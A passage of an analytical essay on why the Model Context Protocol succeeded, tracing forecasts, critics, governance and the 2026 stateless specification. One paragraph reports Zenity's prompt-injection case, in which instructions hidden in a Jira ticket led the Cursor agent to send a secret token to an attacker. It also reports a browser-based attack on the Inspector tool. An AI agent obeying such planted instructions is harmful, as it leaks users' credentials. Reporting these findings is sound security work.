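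Chase and Campos also disagreed about plugins. Chase conceded that MCP resembled them but said its ecosystem was already far larger. Campos found 893 servers in a directory and suggested that Chase was counting tweets. Even Murag's higher figure of more than 1,100 servers was close to the number of plugins in OpenAI's store, so Chase's stronger argument was that models had become better at using tools.

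Campos's remaining complaints were about design. He asked why a protocol for tools also had to handle prompts and requests for model output, and why it needed two-way communication. He wanted a stateless protocol, in which each request stands alone and any server machine can answer it, because engineers had long known that this makes online services easier to run at scale. MCP's creators had deliberately chosen otherwise, though a later revision moved towards Campos's position.

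This fits poorly with the last step in Wang's theory. According to Campos, MCP had repeated a known mistake, yet developers kept adopting it. A standard with enough momentum can apparently survive a serious flaw until its maintainers fix it.

The writer and technologist Anil Dash (2025) went further in *MCP is the coming of Web 2.0 2.0*, calling the specification "kinda mid" and little more than a set of vague ideas, where Wang had found it "VERY good". Dash argued that slightly under-specified protocols often win once all the main companies adopt them, as HTML did on the web. He gave much of the credit to the second company to adopt a protocol, which has to resist the temptation to improve it. Reece (2025) saw the same attitude in an interview with Microsoft's Kevin Scott: some people at the company would have designed MCP differently, but compatibility made up for its shortcomings. Dash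 and Wang agree that adoption creates the value, but if Dash is right, the quality of the specification explains much less of MCP's success than Wang thought.

### One case and an interested author

Wang studied a single success, within weeks of the surge in interest he wanted to explain. He ranked his reasons but gave them no weights, and several overlap. Anthropic's size, its reputation and its official software all came from the same company at the same time, so readers cannot tell from MCP alone which of them mattered. The two earlier failures don't settle this either. If a standard needs every ingredient, whichever one was missing can explain each failure. Latent Space also extended the list in April 2025, adding the team's quick response to feedback as a seventh reason and citing the revision of 26 March, which came after Wang's essay.

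He also stood to gain from MCP's popularity, and not only as host of the workshop. The April post opened by announcing a dedicated MCP track at his next conference and invited readers to "apply to speak or sponsor". Sponsorship is a substantial part of that business, and by August 2026 AI Engineer listed more than 200 expo and sponsorship partners. This doesn't mean he was insincere, and he admitted that he had underestimated MCP even after booking the workshop. But by his own theory, influential people help make a standard valuable by saying that it is. Wang, with his newsletter and conference, was one of those people, so announcing that MCP had won may have helped it win.

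## How the forecast fared, April 2025 to December 2026

Wang's prediction came true sooner than he expected. OpenAI announced its support for MCP on 26 March 2025, a few weeks after the essay. On 3 April, Latent Space reported that Google had followed, and said the two announcements effectively confirmed that MCP had won. MCP had also already passed OpenAPI in GitHub stars, which Wang had forecast for July. OpenAI's decision is much better evidence than the stars. OpenAI competes directly with Anthropic and already had its own way of connecting models to tools, so it had little reason to adopt a rival's protocol unless developers wanted it. The news about Google was vaguer, and a day after the post, Wang said in an interview that Google had announced something, but "I don't know what they announced".

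The same post added a seventh reason for MCP's success, that its team "acts very quickly on feedback". The evidence was the revision of 26 March, which changed how clients connect to remote servers. At launch, a client had to stay connected indefinitely, which the protocol's creators admitted was demanding for anyone running a large service. The revision allowed a server to answer ordinary web requests one at a time. A server could also support streaming and let clients resume a session after losing their connection. The revision also added authorisation rules based on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets users authorise one program to act on their account in another without giving it their password.

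The seventh reason is right about the team's speed. The team substantially revised MCP four months after launch, but later had to redo both parts of that revision. According to the December 2025 notes to Latent Space's *One Year of MCP*, the March authorisation rules had not been ready for large companies, and a June revision fixed them. In July 2026 the maintainers removed the resumable streams.

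### Three forecasts on TBPN

On 4 April 2025 Wang appeared on TBPN (2025), a live technology show hosted by John Coogan and Jordi Hays. He moderated his position because people had started to treat him as a salesman for MCP. He said that MCP was only a protocol, and that nobody had been excited by the invention of REST, the usual style for web APIs, but by the applications it made possible. He expected the best agent companies to use MCP without depending on it. He also made three forecasts.

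Wang thought any challenger to MCP would come from Google, which already had built-in connections to Gmail, Calendar and YouTube. Days later Google launched a protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), but it was for communication between agents. One agent uses A2A to find another, give it a task and collect the result. IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A in August 2025. Google meanwhile supported MCP, and one of its senior cloud engineers publicly endorsed the July 2026 revision. The serious challenge to MCP came from developers who thought they didn't need a protocol.

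The boundary between A2A and MCP was never entirely clear. MCP's creators had told Latent Space that they didn't know whether MCP should also become a way for agents to communicate. By December 2025, MCP had an experimental feature called Tasks for work that might take hours, and Latent Space's notes list handoffs between agents as one of its uses.

Wang was more enthusiastic about servers that also act as clients. He expected these to become agents that direct other agents without the user knowing, starting around the end of 2025 or early 2026. The design still allows this, but there is little sign that such networks became common. One of MCP's creators had suggested that a real agent of this kind, unlike a mere relay, might use sampling, the feature that lets a server use the client's model. Few clients ever supported sampling, and the maintainers deprecated it in July 2026, so it still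 works but new software should not use it. A server can still run an agent, but its builder now has to arrange access to a model separately.

Wang's last forecast was about the five or six start-ups building registries of MCP servers. He disclosed that he lived with someone from one of them, Smithery, but he doubted their chances because Anthropic was planning an official registry and "the big lab official solution always wins". Hays objected that Anthropic's competitors would not want to rely on a registry it controlled.

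The official registry opened in September 2025, but Latent Space's December notes describe curated registries, including Smithery's and GitHub's, that operate alongside it. Large companies also built their own. Uber and Amazon described internal registries at a conference in April 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026). A single official registry cannot easily apply every company's rules. Uber, for example, checks outside servers much more strictly than its own, and Amazon scans for dangerous combinations of tools.

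Wang had also warned Latent Space's listeners against trusting a registry's ratings, because the next update to a popular server could be malicious. He recommended watching a server's traffic with Inspector, Anthropic's debugging tool. His warning was sound, but Inspector had security problems of its own. At the April 2026 conference, the security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh demonstrated an attack on Inspector in which a malicious website could use the visitor's browser to call tools on an MCP server running on the same computer. In Chrome, the attack took about three seconds.

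### From Anthropic to a foundation

In the April 2025 interview, Wang asked whether Anthropic should give MCP to a non-profit foundation, as Facebook had done with GraphQL. He thought it was too early. The creators wanted other AI companies to have a stake in the protocol, but feared "death by committee" if a formal standards process slowed them down.

Eight months later, on 9 December 2025, the Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), and Anthropic donated MCP to it. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and Block contributed its agent, goose. Willison (2026) lists the eight founding members at the top level, which cost $350,000: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Block, Bloomberg and Cloudflare. The donation partly answered Hays's objection, since competitors no longer had to rely on a protocol Anthropic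 owned. The donation cannot explain why MCP won, because OpenAI and Google had already adopted the protocol.

Latent Space marked the occasion with an episode featuring Soria Parra, OpenAI's Nick Cooper, Block's Brad Howes and Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation. Much of it concerned the less visible use of MCP inside companies. The March authorisation rules had caused trouble there because they did not properly separate the server that holds the data from the service that checks users' identities. Large companies normally have one central login system and want every other program to rely on it. The June revision separated the two roles.

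The episode also has a segment titled "Skills vs MCP: Complementary Not Competing". Agent Skills is Anthropic's format for folders of instructions and scripts that an agent reads when needed. According to Summify's automated summary, *One Year of MCP* (2025), the distinction was that a skill supplies knowledge of how to do a job, while MCP supplies the connection and authentication. Many developers disagreed, and this became the main dispute of 2026. Wang appears to have said little in public about MCP that year.

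### The case for command-line tools

The complaint began with the number of tokens that tool descriptions use. Tokens are the words or pieces of words in which a model reads text, and a model can take in only a limited number at once. In August 2025 the programmer Geoffrey Huntley estimated how much of this limit the descriptions used in coding tools such as Cursor. Claude 4 could read 200,000 tokens, and the coding tool's own instructions took about 24,000, which left 176,000. GitHub's MCP server added 93 tool descriptions, which took another 55,000 tokens, or 31% of what remained. Three servers of that size would leave 11,000 tokens for the user's work.

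By October, GitHub had cut its server's token use from nearly 50,000 at launch to 23,000, according to the developer Peter Steinberger. But Steinberger and Willison both preferred command-line tools, programs that a user runs by typing commands in a terminal. Models' training data includes many examples of GitHub's command-line tool, gh, so a coding agent can use it without any description. If the agent makes a mistake, it can read the program's help text and try again.

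Passing data between tools through MCP also used extra tokens and risked errors. When an agent copied a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a Salesforce customer record with ordinary MCP calls, for example, the whole transcript passed through the model. In November 2025 Anthropic proposed that clients turn MCP tools into functions in a programming language. The model could then write a short program to move the transcript without the text passing through the model. Willison liked the idea but pointed out that Anthropic had not released any code for it.

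Skills offered another way to save tokens, because an agent reads only a short summary until it needs the full instructions. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) stopped using the MCP server for Sentry, an error-tracking service, even though he thought it was one of the better designed MCP servers. It used about 8,000 tokens as soon as he loaded it. He had Claude write and maintain a skill instead. He admitted the skill was probably quite buggy, but the agent could fix it whenever it broke.

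By the spring of 2026 some critics wanted to abandon MCP altogether. Conffab's *MCP is dead. Long live the CLI* (2026) quotes a post dated 28 February in which a developer argued that MCP "provides no real-world benefit" and noted that the popular agent OpenClaw did not support it. The post reached the top of the forum Hacker News. In the discussion there, its apparent author granted that MCP probably made sense where command-line tools were hard to use. Max Musing's *MCP is dead, apparently* lists other critics: Perplexity's chief technology officer said the company was moving away from MCP internally, the investor Garry Tan wrote that it "sucks honestly", and the entrepreneur Pieter Levels called it useless.

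Coogan had raised a similar objection on TBPN a year earlier, asking why a model couldn't read an API's documentation and write the connection itself each time. Wang replied that this would be wasteful and would miss unusual cases that a well-tested integration already handled. That is a good argument against writing new code for every task, but it doesn't apply to gh, which is itself a well-tested integration.

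### What MCP still offered

Soria Parra blamed the high token use on clients that gave the model every tool description at once. At the April 2026 conference he reported that MCP tools had taken up 22% of a 200,000-token limit in Claude Code, or 44,000 tokens. Anthropic then added a search function that finds tools as the model needs them, and the number of tokens fell almost to zero. "They're client problems, not protocol problems," he said. The result supports him on tool descriptions, though clients without such a search function still use the full number of tokens. Tool search also doesn't reduce the tokens used when large results pass through the model.

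Command-line tools lose some of their advantage when they aren't in a model's training data. In a May 2026 discussion on Hacker News, one participant asked whether companies would be any worse off writing command-line tools for agents instead of MCP servers. Another replied that an agent has to learn an unfamiliar command-line tool each time, while an MCP server describes itself. Amazon has this problem on a large scale because its internal tools are absent from most models' training data. Its engineers use both MCP and skills. OpenAI's Cooper likewise said of MCP and command-line tools that "you clearly want both," in a talk described in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Are MCP and CLIs Competing?*

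Other defenders thought MCP's main value was security. Kenton Varda's argument about authentication was an early example. Willison had stopped using MCP with coding agents by November 2025, but he came to a similar view. In September 2026 he conceded that there was "almost no reason to use MCPs" with a coding agent that has a terminal and unrestricted internet access. For more cautious setups, he wanted four things that MCP made easier to provide: control over which services the agent could reach, authentication that hid the keys, a simple way for users to connect new services, and a detailed log of what the agent had done.

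These features allow restrictions, but somebody still has to impose them. In August 2025 the security company Zenity showed how an attacker could hide instructions in a customer's support request, which then became a ticket in Jira, a task tracker. When a developer asked Cursor to look at the ticket through a Jira MCP server, the agent sometimes followed the instructions and sent a secret access token to the attacker's website, even though the server was working as intended. Cursor responded by advising users to review each server and connect only those that access trusted content.

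The authorisation rules may explain why companies kept using MCP after developers found cheaper ways to call tools, though the rules came too late to explain the victory Wang announced in March 2025.

*MCP is Dead; Long Live MCP!* (chrlschn.dev, 2026) argues that for most purposes a local server adds needless complexity compared with a simple command-line tool, but calls a remote server that a whole organisation can share "an absolute game changer". If that is right, the critics were largely correct about the kind of server Anthropic launched in 2024, and the protocol lasted because its main use changed.

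### The July 2026 specification

Remote servers exposed the weakness that Campos had criticised in March 2025. Before a client could use a server, the two had to exchange introductory messages, and the server could then open a numbered session. If a company ran three copies of its server to handle heavy traffic, one copy might open a session and the next request might go to another copy, which would reject it because it had no record of that session number. To prevent this, the company had to send all of a client's requests to the same copy or give all three a shared record of sessions. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, describes these workarounds as extra infrastructure unrelated to MCP's purpose.

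The specification of 28 July 2026 made the protocol stateless. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. The announcement on the project's official blog described this as one of the changes developers had requested most (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request also includes the operation and tool names in a header, so a company's security software can block or count certain calls without reading the full message.

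Applications can still keep track of earlier steps. A shopping server could create a basket and return its number, which the model would include in later calls. The maintainers found that this worked better than a hidden session because the model can see the number and pass it between tools. Questions to the user work similarly. If a tool needs permission to delete data, the server replies that it needs more input. The client asks the user, then resends the original request with the answer attached.

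According to the final list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers removed some features immediately and deprecated others, which will keep working for at least 12 months.

| Feature | Purpose | Status | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Let a server remember a client between requests | Removed | Reference numbers that the model passes back |
| Resumable streams | Let a client recover a reply after losing its connection | Removed | The client sends the request again |
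| Sampling | Let a server use the client's model | Deprecated | The server contacts a model provider directly |
| Roots | Tell a server which folders are relevant | Deprecated | Folder names in tool inputs or server settings |
| Logging | Send a server's log messages to the client | Deprecated | Ordinary logging tools |
| Dynamic client registration | Let a client register with a login service on first contact | Deprecated | A document in which the client describes itself |

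Campos got most of what he wanted. The protocol is stateless, and servers no longer send their own requests to clients, though a client can still open a channel to receive notices of changes. Sampling is being phased out. Prompts, which he had also thought unnecessary in a protocol for tools, remain part of the core.

This was a substantial reversal for MCP's creators, who had told Latent Space in April 2025 that the need for statelessness was mostly temporary and that AI applications would become more stateful. They may still be right about applications, since Tasks, now an optional extension, supports long-running work. But they no longer expect the protocol itself to keep track of that work. Soria Parra called the new version MCP's most important release since remote servers arrived.

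The changes also weaken Wang's "AI-native" argument. When Coogan asked him how MCP differed from an ordinary API, Wang listed resources, prompts, tools, sampling, roots and transport (the way messages travel). The maintainers have deprecated sampling and roots and redesigned the main remote transport to behave more like the rest of the web. They have also deprecated dynamic client registration, which Varda had suggested might be the most important advance in the specification, but its replacement serves the same purpose.

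### Adoption by late 2026

The public campaign against MCP did not stop its growth. In April 2026 Soria Parra reported more than 110 million downloads a month of the official software kits. By late July the figure was over 400 million according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), and close to 500 million according to the protocol's maintainers. Downloads do not measure the number of users, because automated systems download the same software repeatedly and other packages include the kits. Two of those packages are OpenAI's kit for building agents and LangChain, which Wang had listed among MCP's defeated rivals.

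Figures from individual companies give a better idea of actual use. Uber has more than 1,500 agents active each month, and they run over 60,000 times a week. Its MCP gateway turns Uber's internal services into tools the agents can use, and one of its engineers said that MCP servers "make AI usable at Uber". In July, Claude's directory listed more than 950 servers, and Anthropic said millions of people used them every day.

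Several influential people said in early 2026 that MCP was not valuable, but downloads roughly quadrupled between April and July. This weakens Wang's claim that MCP is valuable because influencers say it is. Influencers may have helped at the beginning, when developers were unsure which standard others would choose. Once OpenAI, Google and thousands of other developers had built support for MCP, they had little reason to remove it over a few hostile posts.

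On 22 October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had 305 member organisations, up from 170 in April. On the same day Anthropic donated Agent Skills to the foundation, as Willison had predicted in December 2025. The foundation now hosts both MCP and the format that some critics had wanted to use in its place.
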